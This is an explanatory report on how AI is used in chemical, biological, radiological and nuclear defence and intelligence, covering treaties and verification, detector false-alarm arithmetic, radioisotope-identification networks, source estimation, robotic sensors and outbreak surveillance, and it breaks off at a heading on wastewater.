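# AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence and intelligence, and the risk of an arms race

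## What CBRN defence and intelligence are

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defence means detecting poisonous, infectious or radioactive hazards, protecting people against them and recovering afterwards. CBRN intelligence means finding out who has these kinds of weapons, who wants them and who might use them. Armed forces, laboratories and inspectorates did both jobs long before computers could help. They are now turning to artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, mostly to sort sensor readings, satellite pictures, medical records or documents when there are too many for people to get through.

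CBRN covers more than weapons. NATO's *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* (2026) defines CBRN material as any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance that may endanger the alliance's people, territory or forces, whatever its origin. It reserves the term "weapon of mass destruction" for weapons that use such material and can cause widespread devastation. A leaking tank at a chemical works and a natural epidemic are therefore both CBRN hazards. When an alarm goes off, nobody yet knows whether the cause is an accident, a disease or an attack. Attribution, establishing who caused an event and whether they meant to, is a separate and usually slower job.

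### Four hazards and how they differ

Chemical hazards are toxic substances. Some injure people within minutes, so a laboratory result the next morning comes too late to protect anyone downwind. Many are invisible, and a detector has to distinguish them from the exhaust, smoke and industrial fumes already in the air around a battlefield or city. These problems have led to interest in stand-off detection, which means identifying a hazard from a distance. One instrument for this is the hyperspectral camera, which splits the light from each point of a scene into many narrow bands. Gases absorb light in characteristic patterns, and software compares the pattern at each point with a stored reference, called a library spectrum.

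In *Developing CBRN Situational Understanding for Decision Support*, the US Army chemist Alan Samuels (2026) describes a 2018 test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in which such a camera picked out a stand-in chemical at 2.5 km and at 5.1 km. The result is encouraging, but radar had already pointed the camera at the right place, the published images come from a company, Spectrum Photonics, and Samuels gives no count of false alarms.

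Biological hazards are disease-causing organisms and the toxins that living things produce. Infections are hard to detect early because people feel well for days after exposure, and their first symptoms resemble those of ordinary winter illnesses. Biological agents are also harder than chemicals to distinguish from the background, because air, soil and sewage are full of harmless microbes. Samuels points to two ways of detecting them sooner: sequencing all the genetic material in samples of air or wastewater, without choosing a target in advance, and monitoring troops' bodily signs for the onset of illness. Both are forms of biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data for signs of disease or biological attack. Because of these difficulties, NATO (2025), in its *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defence Concept*, treats medical diagnosis and health surveillance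 as possible parts of detection, "especially for biological incidents".

Correctly identifying an organism does not establish whether it arrived naturally, by accident or through deliberate release. NATO's *CBRN Defence Policy* (2022), on which the later concept builds, warns that an adversary may exploit this kind of ambiguity to delay attribution and confuse decisions.

Radiological hazards come from radioactive material that reaches people without a nuclear explosion. People cannot see or smell radiation, but instruments can detect very small amounts of it, so sensing it is comparatively easy. Interpreting a reading is harder, because radiation also comes from rocks, building materials, cosmic rays, some ordinary cargo and patients who have recently had certain hospital treatments. Harm can appear within hours of a very large dose, or as cancer decades after a smaller one.

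Noticing a nuclear explosion, by contrast, doesn't require a sophisticated detector. To be useful, detection has to happen months or years earlier, while a state is acquiring material, building plants or moving missiles, so it depends mostly on intelligence and inspection. Analysts and inspectors have to distinguish weapons work from legitimate activity in power stations, research reactors, and the mining and fuel industries that supply them.

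### Defence, intelligence and weapons work

NATO divides CBRN defence into three lines of effort: prevent, protect and recover. Its 2025 concept groups the practical work into five areas: detection, identification and monitoring; CBRN information management; physical protection; hazard management, which includes avoiding and removing contamination; and medical care. Intelligence is a separate activity that supports this work by assessing an adversary's capabilities, intentions and likely targets, which planners use to decide what to buy and whom to protect. Defence units need to know what is in the air at their own position now, while intelligence analysts try to establish what another government is doing at sites they cannot visit.

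Offensive work is the development, production and stockpiling of weapons and the means to deliver them. NATO states that none of its members has a chemical or biological weapons programme, though the alliance openly keeps nuclear weapons and says it will do so for as long as such weapons exist. Offensive and defensive work are clearly separate on paper but harder to separate in practice. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins the following February, but kept a military research programme confined to defensive purposes, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A laboratory that tests detectors or vaccines may need a little of whatever they guard against. Such equipment and skills are dual use, meaning they serve both peaceful or defensive purposes and hostile ones. To tell defensive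 work from offensive work, an outsider has to judge purpose and quantity, which are much harder to observe than a building.

Several kinds of body do the work:

- Armed forces keep specialist units. NATO's Combined Joint CBRN Defence Task Force, for instance, consists of a multinational battalion and an assessment team, and one member state leads it for twelve months at a time.
- Defence laboratories design and test the equipment. Samuels works for one such organisation, the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command.
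- Intelligence agencies collect secret and public information about other states and armed groups. They answer to one government and publish little, so outsiders can rarely check how well their methods perform.
- International inspectors answer to the members of a treaty organisation, and they go where the treaty and the host state let them.

Civilian health services belong on the list as well, since a doctor may be the first person to meet a biological attack.

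### What the three treaties ban, and who checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the convention's 189 member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they hold, and not to help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The convention permits work on biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a defensive laboratory can legally hold the same organisms as a banned weapons laboratory.

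The BWC has no inspectors. A small support unit in Geneva services it on an annual budget of just over 2.1 million US dollars, according to the United Nations leaflet *Biological Weapons Convention*, which uses membership data from September 2024. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Diplomats have long argued over this lack of verification (agreed ways to check whether a state keeps to a treaty).

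The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on both counts. It bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their development, production and stockpiling, and it obliges members to destroy their existing weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention and has 193 member states, according to OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. Members declare their relevant activities, and inspectors check weapons sites and parts of the civilian chemical industry. Any member that doubts another's compliance may also request a surprise "challenge inspection", which the other has no right to refuse, according to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

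Syria shows how far a declaration can fall short. In January 2026 a UN disarmament official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons programme, on top of the 26 it had declared. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* adds that the OPCW plans to visit all of them and that some are in dangerous areas.

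The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Madden explains in *Viewpoint* (2026) that safeguards are technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Almost 850 people do this work, according to the IAEA's *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation*.

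Inspectors can conclude much more about some states than others. For 2024, the IAEA concluded in *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* that all nuclear material in 75 states with the fullest kind of agreement had remained in peaceful use. For another 92 states, it could conclude this only about declared material. That is a much weaker conclusion, because a secret programme would by definition use undeclared material. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities, so the system does not measure their arsenals.

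Verification also depends on access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped all its field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there. By the time of the Director General's statement to the Board of Governors that June, inspectors had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and none at Iran's other declared sites (IAEA, 2026).

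### The AI methods, and how to count their mistakes

Automation is attractive because the IAEA has so much imagery to review. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category. Its developers show it many examples labelled with the right answer (this spectrum is a toxic gas, this one is diesel exhaust), and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. It then gives each new case a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold that people have chosen. Real attacks are rare, so developers in this field have few real examples and train and test on stand-in substances and simulations. How well the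 program would perform in a real attack is therefore partly a guess.

Anomaly detection does not require examples of attacks. The program learns what is normal, such as the usual number of fever cases in a district each week or the usual traffic at a plant's gate, and flags departures from it. It does not explain them, so the cause could be a public holiday, a broken sensor or a covert weapons programme.

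Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets them translate, summarise and answer questions, which makes them useful to analysts with thousands of foreign-language reports to read. They can also write false statements as fluently as true ones, so an analyst still has to trace any important claim back to a document.

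Sensor fusion means combining several sources into one picture. Samuels describes a chain in which radar spots an incoming shell and directs a hyperspectral camera and a lidar (an instrument that sends out laser light and measures what bounces back) towards it. The lidar maps the cloud, and a drone flies into the cloud to take a sample. A data system called CBRN Support to Command and Control then merges the readings and projects where the hazard will drift. No single sensor is enough. A lidar map shows where a cloud is and how dense it is, but not necessarily what it contains. One map that Samuels reproduces shows both a simulated biological agent and smoke from a burning tyre. But fusion helps only to the extent that the sensors go wrong for different reasons. If the same smoke sets off false alarms in two sensors, the second alarm adds very little to the first.

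All of these tools make mistakes, and three quantities describe them. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a system flags as threats. The missed-detection rate is the share of real threats that it fails to flag. Setting the threshold to make a system more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the cases the system examines, and it does not depend on how well the system works.

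People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. Write $b$ for the base rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $m$ for the rate of missed detections. Then the share of alarms that are *real* is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}$$

and when $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator can swamp the first even if $f$ is small. A vendor who quotes $f$ alone has told a buyer rather little about what an alarm will mean in use.

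### Protection as seen by a rival

In the study of international politics, an arms race is a build-up in which each state expands its capabilities in response to a rival's. Spending that grows for purely domestic reasons is not an arms race.

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. Doubt about what the other side's preparations are for is enough to create one, even if neither side means harm.

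Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from accusations to air strikes. Governments may escalate deliberately or by mistake.

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on it. It makes a crisis more stable, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to strike first, and its enemy has less to gain from striking first.

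Defensive AI could contribute to an arms race, even though it also has clear benefits. Gas detectors and disease surveillance save lives, and the British government, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026) to the OPCW, expects AI to offer opportunities for verification even as it may change the threat. But under prevention, NATO's 2022 policy includes being ready to respond against the source of an attack and to eliminate an aggressor's weapons of mass destruction. The policy also counts defence as a deterrent, on the grounds that good protection reduces what an adversary could hope to gain from such weapons. NATO sees that as a reason to invest, but a government that relies on those weapons for its own safety could see the same investment as a threat to its security. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense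 Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists arms races and strategic stability as topics for study.

The central question is whether tools built to protect a state can make its rivals less secure, and whether those rivals would then respond in ways that leave both sides worse off. The answer may differ between a gas detector and software that searches satellite images for missile launchers.

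## Detecting chemical and radiological hazards and predicting their spread

To detect a gas cloud or a stray radioactive source, an instrument measures light, molecules or radiation, and a program compares the readings with stored patterns. If the match is good enough, an alarm sounds. Other software then estimates where the hazard came from and where the wind will take it. AI can do some of the work at each step, but how much it improves on older methods varies a lot from step to step. The best public evidence is about radiation, partly because laboratories can simulate gamma rays fairly well and publish the results, while few are allowed to handle chemical weapons.

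### How a reading becomes a list of numbers

Search vehicles often carry a sodium iodide crystal, which gives off a tiny flash whenever a gamma photon (a particle of high-energy light) leaves energy in it. The more energy the photon leaves, the brighter the flash. Software counts the flashes in each of a series of energy ranges, called bins, over a set time, often one second. The list of counts is called a spectrum. Each radioactive isotope emits photons at characteristic energies, so it tends to raise the counts in a few particular bins. The pattern is always imperfect, because many photons leave only part of their energy in the crystal and are counted in a lower bin, and because natural background radiation constantly adds photons.

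In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) tried dividing energies from 10 to 3,000 kiloelectronvolts into between 32 and 256 bins, with narrower bins at the low end. They stacked several consecutive spectra into a grid, with energy across and time down, so that a program could treat a few seconds of driving as a picture. A source beside the road appears as a brief brightening in certain columns.

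Chemical instruments produce lists too. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser shines on a sample, and a small part of the light comes back at slightly different wavelengths, which depend on the bonds in the molecules. *Rapid Machine Learning-Driven Detection of Pesticides and Dyes Using Raman Spectroscopy* (Quach, Phuoc and colleagues, 2025) names three limits on the technique outside the laboratory: noise, overlap between the bands of different substances, and fluorescence, a glow from the sample that can hide the signal. The hyperspectral camera that the US Army tested at Dugway produces a list for every point in its picture.

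The counts in each bin can reveal a pattern that the total hides. Suppose the normal background in five bins is 20, 18, 15, 12 and 10 counts, and a new reading gives 21, 19, 27, 13 and 9. The total has risen from 75 to 89, which happens often enough by chance to be only weak evidence of a source. But nearly all of the rise is in the third bin, where a count of 27 against an expected 15 is much less likely to be chance. If a known isotope has its peak in that bin, the reading is some evidence that the isotope is present.

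### Matching against a library, and learning from examples

*Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that does this comparison for the full spectrum. The program first fits the new spectrum using only a mixture of a few typical background shapes (usually three). It then repeats the fit for each isotope in a library, adding that isotope's shape to the background mixture. An extra shape almost always improves the fit a little, so the program has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

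Write $L_B$ for the misfit with background alone and $L_i$ for the misfit after adding isotope $i$. The score for that isotope is

$$2(L_B - L_i)$$

and if the highest score in the library passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm and reports that isotope. In one example with caesium-137, which has many industrial uses, the score was 36.8 against a threshold of 21.6.

This is already a simple form of machine learning. The method learns the background shapes from data using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits spectra into parts that add up to the whole, while people supply the isotope shapes. An expert can look at either kind of shape and see what it represents.

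A neural network learns to detect and identify radiation sources from labelled examples. It can in principle pick up combinations of features, or changes over several seconds, that a library of known patterns doesn't include. Bachleda and colleagues trained a network on simulated drives to sort samples into 25 categories (background and 24 kinds of source). About 98.5% of a typical set of training samples contained only background, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 98.5% of the time. The team therefore used a training rule that gives extra weight to the examples the network gets wrong.

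### What an alarm threshold costs

Both kinds of method compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The trade-off is easiest to see in the simplest detector, which only counts photons.

Radioactive decay is random, so the count varies from second to second even when nothing around the detector changes. Suppose it averages 100 counts per one-second measurement, and the alarm sounds at 130 or more. Counts like these follow a Poisson distribution, whose typical scatter is the square root of the average, here 10. An alarm at 130 is therefore three standard deviations above normal, which sounds safe. The chance of a false alarm in any one measurement is

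$$P(N \ge 130) = \sum_{n=130}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-100}\,100^{n}}{n!} \approx 0.0023$$

or about 23 in 10,000 measurements. (The bell curve that people often use as a shortcut gives only about 14, because it is too thin at the upper end.) At one measurement a second, 10,000 measurements take less than three hours, and the crew would be stopping for a false alarm roughly every seven minutes.

Raising the threshold fixes this but makes the detector miss more real sources. Suppose also that a real source adds 40 counts on average to one measurement when the vehicle passes it.

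| Alarm sounds at | False alarms in 10,000 measurements | Chance of catching the source in one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 130 counts | 23 | 81% |
| 140 counts | 0.9 | 51% |
| 143 counts | 0.3 | 41% |

The last row is included because Jones and colleagues give one false alarm in eight hours as an example of what search teams can tolerate. At one measurement a second, that is a false-alarm rate of about 3.5 in 100,000. At that rate, this detector would miss the source more often than it detected it. Most alarms could still be false, because real sources are rare.

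All of this assumes that the background stays at 100. If it drifts up by only 10%, to 110, a threshold of 130 produces about 340 false alarms in 10,000 measurements, fifteen times as many as before. Much of the work in this field goes into tracking the background.

### How well the methods do in published tests

Bachleda and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested their networks on RADAI, a public benchmark built by three other US national laboratories and Louisiana State University. It contains 300 simulated drives for training and 300 for testing. The drives last about an hour each and go past offices and parks, over a bridge and through a tunnel, sometimes in the rain. The team submitted its answers to the benchmark's competition leaderboard for scoring, so the result is more independent than most in the field. The table shows the share of sources that the best neural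 network and the older template method detected under three limits on false alarms.

| Limit on false alarms | Neural network | Template method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one an hour | 43% | 42% |
| Fewer than one in four hours | 21% | 33% |
| Fewer than one in eight hours | 16% | 30% |

The two methods performed about equally well with a loose limit, but the template method found nearly twice as many sources with the strict limit that search teams tend to want, so the first row alone would mislead a buyer.

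The benchmark's designers deliberately made the sources faint, aiming for about even odds of detection by existing methods at one false alarm in eight hours, so the low percentages do not predict how well the methods would detect a strong source. The detection rates are safer to compare than the paper's figures for how often each method named the right isotope. The paper defines this identification rate as the detection rate multiplied by the classification rate, but the printed figures do not match that definition (0.4334 times 0.3965 is about 0.17, and the table has 0.2950).

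Jones and colleagues ran several older methods on RADAI data and found that those that used more information performed better. Plain counting performed worst, as the five-bin example suggests. They also ran outdoor tests with detectors on vehicles in urban and rural places, using four sources and six distances, with eight passes at each distance. With false alarms limited to one an hour, their newest method detected most of the sources from further away than its two rivals did. Such field evidence is scarce, though the developers were testing their own product. They could not include commercial methods, because the companies that sell them keep them secret.

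### From the simulator to the street

A detector that works well in one place can fail in another. The same team trained two versions of their program on spectra from Washington, D.C., and ran both on spectra from rural New Mexico. The version with a fixed background model raised many false alarms because the ground and buildings there give off a different mixture of radiation. The adaptive version refits its background model every ten minutes, using the most recent hour of readings that raised no alarm. It also raised many false alarms at first, but the number fell after the first refit.

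Rain causes a similar problem by washing natural radioactive material out of the air. A fixed model whose training data included no rain would probably keep raising false alarms for hours after the rain stopped. Over a 25-hour recording that included a shower, the adaptive version raised far fewer false alarms.

Neural networks can also lose accuracy on real measurements because most of their training data come from simulation. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) trained a network on a million simulated spectra covering 32 isotopes and tested it on real spectra from a handheld detector. It identified the correct isotope 75% of the time. Further training on just 64 labelled real spectra raised its accuracy to 96%, compared with 80% for a network trained only on those 64.

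So simulation is useful, and adding a small amount of real data helps a lot. But the test was easy. Each real spectrum contained one source with a strong signal, and the researchers note that about 500 real examples are enough for a network to get every answer right. A network that gets a quarter of its answers wrong on this test could do worse on a city street.

The simulation-only network was also overconfident. Its confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points after the extra training. An operator who sees such a score has no way of telling that it is wrong. The network trained only on 64 real spectra relied on a single peak that two medical isotopes share, and it frequently confused them. The network with both kinds of training also used a second peak that sets one of the isotopes apart.

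Labelling real spectra is slow and expensive because somebody has to know what was in front of the detector for each one. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, tried to train a network without labels for the real spectra. Their training rule penalises the network when its internal representation of simulated spectra differs, on average, from that of real ones. Accuracy on real spectra rose from 75% to 90%.

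They also explain that alignment can help somewhat when real readings are noisier than simulated ones or contain a different mix of isotopes. But it should fail if a change in the detector or background alters the shape of an isotope's spectrum in the field, because matching the averages may then align spectra that don't correspond. They add that large neural networks are not yet widely used in gamma spectroscopy, which seems reasonable given the benchmark results above.

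### Chemical detectors and their stand-ins

The same gap is worse in chemical detection, because most researchers cannot collect even 64 examples of real agents. *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences* (2026) describes a system meant to identify chemical weapons among solvents and other interfering substances. The researchers had restricted access to real nerve and blister agents, so they measured legally available substances with a similar structure. The system's accuracy on a real agent therefore depends on how closely the substitute resembles it.

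The 2018 Dugway test has the same limitation because it also used a stand-in. Samuels takes it as a demonstration that the system effectively detects and identifies chemical agents, but the test cannot establish this because it used only one substance and radar had already aimed the camera. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the camera for days over traffic and factories with no release.

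Samuels does not credit the detection to AI. Comparing a pixel with a library spectrum is an older matching method. Machine learning might help separate a faint gas from a cluttered scene, as it might with gamma rays, but the Dugway images don't show whether it would.

### Working out where a release came from

Once sensors detect a hazard, commanders want to know where it will go and where it started. They forecast its spread with a dispersion model. Given the release point, the amount released and the weather, the model calculates how wind carries a gas and how turbulence spreads and dilutes it. It then estimates the expected concentration at each place and time.

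Source estimation uses the same model in reverse, or rather uses it forwards many times. The software picks a candidate source, calculates the readings that it would have produced, compares them with the readings that the sensors actually gave, and moves on to the next candidate. Bayes' rule then turns the comparisons into probabilities:

$$P(s \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(y \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

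Here $y$ stands for the readings and $s$ for a candidate source. $P(s)$ is how likely that candidate seemed before the readings, and $P(y \mid s)$ is how likely the readings would be if that candidate were the true source.

Suppose a team releases a harmless tracer gas at one of three places on an empty industrial estate, and a colleague has to work out which one from two sensors. Before seeing the readings, the colleague treats all three places as equally likely. The sensors read 8 and 5 in arbitrary units, with a typical error of 2 either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the fit for each place is $e^{-d/8}$, where $d$ is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual readings, and the 8 in the exponent is twice the square of the typical error.

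| Candidate | Predicted reading, sensor 1 | Predicted reading, sensor 2 | Fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 10 | 2 | 0.197 | 27% |
| Loading bay | 6 | 6 | 0.535 | 73% |
| Roof vent | 2 | 9 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The loading bay is the best guess, but the car park can't be ruled out. If the colleague had seen a van with gas cylinders in the car park that morning, and so had started with a 60% probability for the car park and 20% for each of the other two locations, the same readings would give 52% for the car park and 47% for the loading bay. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the two locations differently because the starting probabilities differed and the sensor readings were not decisive.

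A mistake about the wind distorts the result more. If the true wind was slightly different from the one assumed, the correct predictions might have been 8 and 4 for the car park and 4 and 8 for the loading bay, which would give the car park a probability of about 95%. Anyone who used the wrong wind would have favoured the wrong place and could not have detected the error from the first table. The method also divides all the probability among the three listed candidates, so one of them will still rank highest even if the gas came from a fourth place.

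In real cases, the amount and time of the release are also unknown. A large release far away and a small one nearby can produce the same reading at a single sensor, so the software needs several well-spaced sensors to tell the possibilities apart. According to Samuels, the US military's CBRN Support to Command and Control software (CSC2) estimates the likely source as well as the downwind drift. He does not explain which method it uses or how often its estimates are right.

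### Fast substitutes for slow models

A search over candidate places, times, amounts and winds might easily involve 10,000 combinations. A simple plume formula, which treats the gas as a steadily widening stream in a constant wind, can calculate them all in moments but is inaccurate around buildings. If a detailed simulation of the air flowing around each building took, say, ten minutes per case, 10,000 cases would take 69 days.

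Engineers can get round this by training a neural network, called a surrogate model or emulator, to imitate the slow model. They run the slow model a few thousand times in advance, with varied winds and release points, and the network learns to predict the result directly from the inputs. If it needs a hundredth of a second per case, the 69 days shrink to less than two minutes. The network reproduces the slow model's errors, because it was trained on that model's results, and adds some of its own.

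Those errors are usually small inside the range of the training data but can be very large outside it. Suppose the slow model calculates the concentration at some spot as 100 divided by the wind speed in metres per second, and the training runs covered only wind speeds between 2 and 5. A crude substitute would be a straight line from 50 at a wind speed of 2 to 20 at a wind speed of 5. At 3.5 it predicts 35, where the slow model gives 29, which may be close enough for a quick warning. At 8 it predicts minus 10, which is impossible because a concentration can't be negative.

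A neural network can follow the curve, so it would be more accurate than a straight line at wind speeds between 2 and 5. But its training data include no wind speed of 8, so its answer there may be wrong and still look plausible, unlike a negative concentration, which is obviously wrong. Sensible precautions are to have the software flag any input outside the training range, use a physical model for those inputs, and test the whole chain against real tracer releases.

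A faster model can't correct a bad wind measurement either, but it lets operators test a hundred slightly different winds and see whether the loading bay still ranks first, which may be the best reason to want one.

### Drones, robots and the word "AI"

The most visible change in CBRN defence is probably the use of uncrewed vehicles to carry detectors into places too dangerous for people. *Role of Uncrewed Vehicles in CBRN Defence* (Sedláčková, 2025), a working paper from a military centre of excellence that does not represent NATO, covers their use in reconnaissance, radiation surveys, air sampling and decontamination. Sedláčková also expects AI to help these vehicles recognise patterns in the data they collect, but discusses this only in general terms.

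Announcements in this area tend not to distinguish between autonomy, ordinary software and AI. Autonomy means that a machine carries out a task without a person steering it. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers have written, and includes most map displays and physical dispersion models. AI here means programs that have learned from data. A drone can fly a programmed route and return without any AI, and an AI program that classifies spectra can run on a laptop with no autonomous machine involved.

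Nino's *Autonomy in Action* (2025), an article from the US military office that manages CBRN defence equipment, includes all three in its definition of an autonomous system, along with sensors and robotics. The office's main project of this kind is CBRN Sensor Integration on Robotic Platforms (CSIRP), which fits detectors to drones and ground vehicles. Its SkyRaider drone carries the portable Joint Chemical Agent Detector. The drone can steer itself to a target, avoid obstacles and finish its programmed mission after losing satellite navigation or radio contact. Its findings appear on soldiers' maps through software that works with CSC2.

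The SkyRaider navigates autonomously, and ordinary software produces the map. Nino writes that the project exploits advances in AI and uses algorithms that combine data, but does not identify which parts use machine learning. Nino also credits autonomous systems with "standoff detection". In the SkyRaider's case, the operator stays at a distance while the detector flies into the hazard, unlike a camera that identifies a gas from 5 km away. This still benefits soldiers, who do not have to put on a protective suit or clean it afterwards if they stay out of the cloud. The article gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

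In April 2026, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) described a trial in which drones, a robot dog and wheeled vehicles moved through an empty shop unit to detect, sample and clean up contamination. Some of the vehicles can climb stairs, open car doors and use tools. Operators can switch the vehicles from autonomous to remote control. The difficulties Dstl lists include poor light, obstacles and high surfaces. Drones also have to cope with indoor air currents and walls that are all the same colour. Dstl published no success rates, and it described the work in terms of autonomy and robotics, without mentioning AI.

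The European Union's main effort is CBRN Surveillance as a Service, which Austria has led since 2018. The European Defence Agency's *EDA Chief Executive visits Austria* (2026) describes it as a "shared service model", in which countries that cannot justify buying specialised equipment alone share a common set. PESCO's *CBRN Surveillance as a Service (CBRN SaaS)* (2025), a leaflet from the EU framework for joint defence projects, describes a network of sensors on drones and ground vehicles that feeds a shared picture of hazards. The leaflet does not mention AI. The trade site CBRNE Central describes the work as mostly integrating existing commercial and military components.

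Integration has taken longer than planned. In 2021 Army Recognition reported that the project would finish by 1 December 2023, but the developers now expect to finish in mid-2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Six EU nations join forces on military tech to cut CBRN risks*. The dates differ partly because the earlier one was for a technical demonstrator, and the partners have since set out to build something that armed forces can use. The PESCO leaflet lists three field tests in Austria for 2025 and three more, in Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia, for 2026. According to stol.it's *Treffen der EU-Verteidigungsminister zu Rüstungseinkäufen*, Austria's defence minister put the total investment at about 15 million euros, which is small for a multinational defence project.

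On 17 November 2026 Austria, Croatia, Germany, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia signed a declaration about buying the project's results together. According to The Brussels Times, they have agreed only to look into it, and any purchase would need approval in each country. France and Hungary are members of the project but did not sign. The newspaper also reports that some of the technology went through an EU exercise in Portugal and showed "potential for operational use", which is too vague to show how well it performed.

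These systems seem among the least likely in this field to alarm a rival on technical grounds, because they detect what is in the air nearby and cannot locate missiles.

Malay Mail (2026) reports that Malaysia's armed forces expect to have a mobile command centre by 2027, a four-wheel-drive vehicle with "AI-powered threat prediction software" from Finland. Brigadier-General Sharuddin Mohd Noh told the newspaper that the software can detect threats, predict the radius of exposure from the weather and start a response within seconds. The article includes no test data to support these claims or show what kind of model the software uses. Dispersion models have predicted exposure from the weather for decades without AI, so the Finnish product may simply be a good plume model, or it may contain a classifier or a fast learned substitute of the kind described above. Sharuddin was more specific about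 training, saying that his troops use substitute chemicals at home and exercise with Canadian forces to gain experience of real agents.

Governments are still looking for a detector that works in crowded public places. In November 2026, UK Defence Innovation's *Rapid Detection of Toxic Gases (Phase 2)* (2026) invited proposals for early warning of unsafe gas levels in busy spaces, offering at least £1 million in total. Entries must start at technology readiness level 4, which roughly means that the device works in a laboratory, and reach level 6 or 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The British government presumably would not fund this work if it could already buy a detector it trusted.

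## Finding disease outbreaks and telling natural from deliberate ones

A working gas detector can warn people in time to put on masks or leave. Warning of a biological attack usually comes after people have breathed in the organism, so its main use is to get them treated before they become seriously ill. Infected people have no symptoms for the first few days, and once they do, they often wait before seeing a doctor. The warning is delayed further because the doctor has to suspect something unusual and a laboratory has to confirm it.

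Biosurveillance is meant to shorten this chain by looking for weaker signs earlier. Weak signs are easier to confuse with harmless events, so earlier warning tends to produce more false alarms. Attribution comes later still, and some investigations have lasted years.

### Clinic records and news reports

Many health departments use syndromic surveillance, which gives them near-real-time data on why people are seeking care. Software sorts the short notes that staff type when a patient arrives ("fever, cough, 3 days") into groups, counts each group by district and day, and flags any count well above normal for that place and season. Although sorting is not the hardest part, language models may well do it better than older keyword lists, since busy nurses abbreviate and misspell.

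Suppose a district averages 100 fever visits a day and the alarm sounds at 130. The arithmetic used earlier for the photon counter gives about 23 false alarms in 10,000 days, or one every 14 months, which a single health department could tolerate. A national system covering 3,000 such districts would get about seven a day. Suppose an outbreak then adds 4 visits on its first day, followed by 8, 16 and 32. The chance of an alarm is about 10% on the third day and 58% on the fourth, by which time 60 patients have come in. A doctor who sees one very strange case could easily detect the outbreak sooner. Real counts also vary more than this calculation assumes, because of weekends, holidays and ordinary flu.

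Other programs scan news reports for signs of outbreaks. HealthMap, run from Boston Children's Hospital, collects online articles and official notices in several languages, identifies the disease and place each one concerns, and maps the results. On 30 December 2019 it picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. That was early, but the human editors of ProMED, a mailing list for disease specialists, posted a fuller notice the same night. Both relied on doctors in Wuhan who had already noticed the cases.

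Patterns learned from what people write can also mislead. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, which used search terms to estimate flu levels, put doctor visits for flu-like illness at about double the official figure, perhaps partly because news coverage had prompted healthy people to search for flu. A program that counts articles has the same weakness, because one frightening story can be copied hundreds of times.

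Governments may also conceal outbreaks. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that the International Health Regulations oblige states to report serious outbreaks but provide no way to enforce this. They blame the lack of enforcement for China's delay in reporting COVID-19, and want ways to detect outbreaks abroad without relying on the host government to report them. *Artificial Intelligence*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how an adversary might feed false health data into a surveillance network to hide an outbreak or invent one. This scenario is hypothetical, but software that reads public text is clearly vulnerable to it.

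### Wastewater

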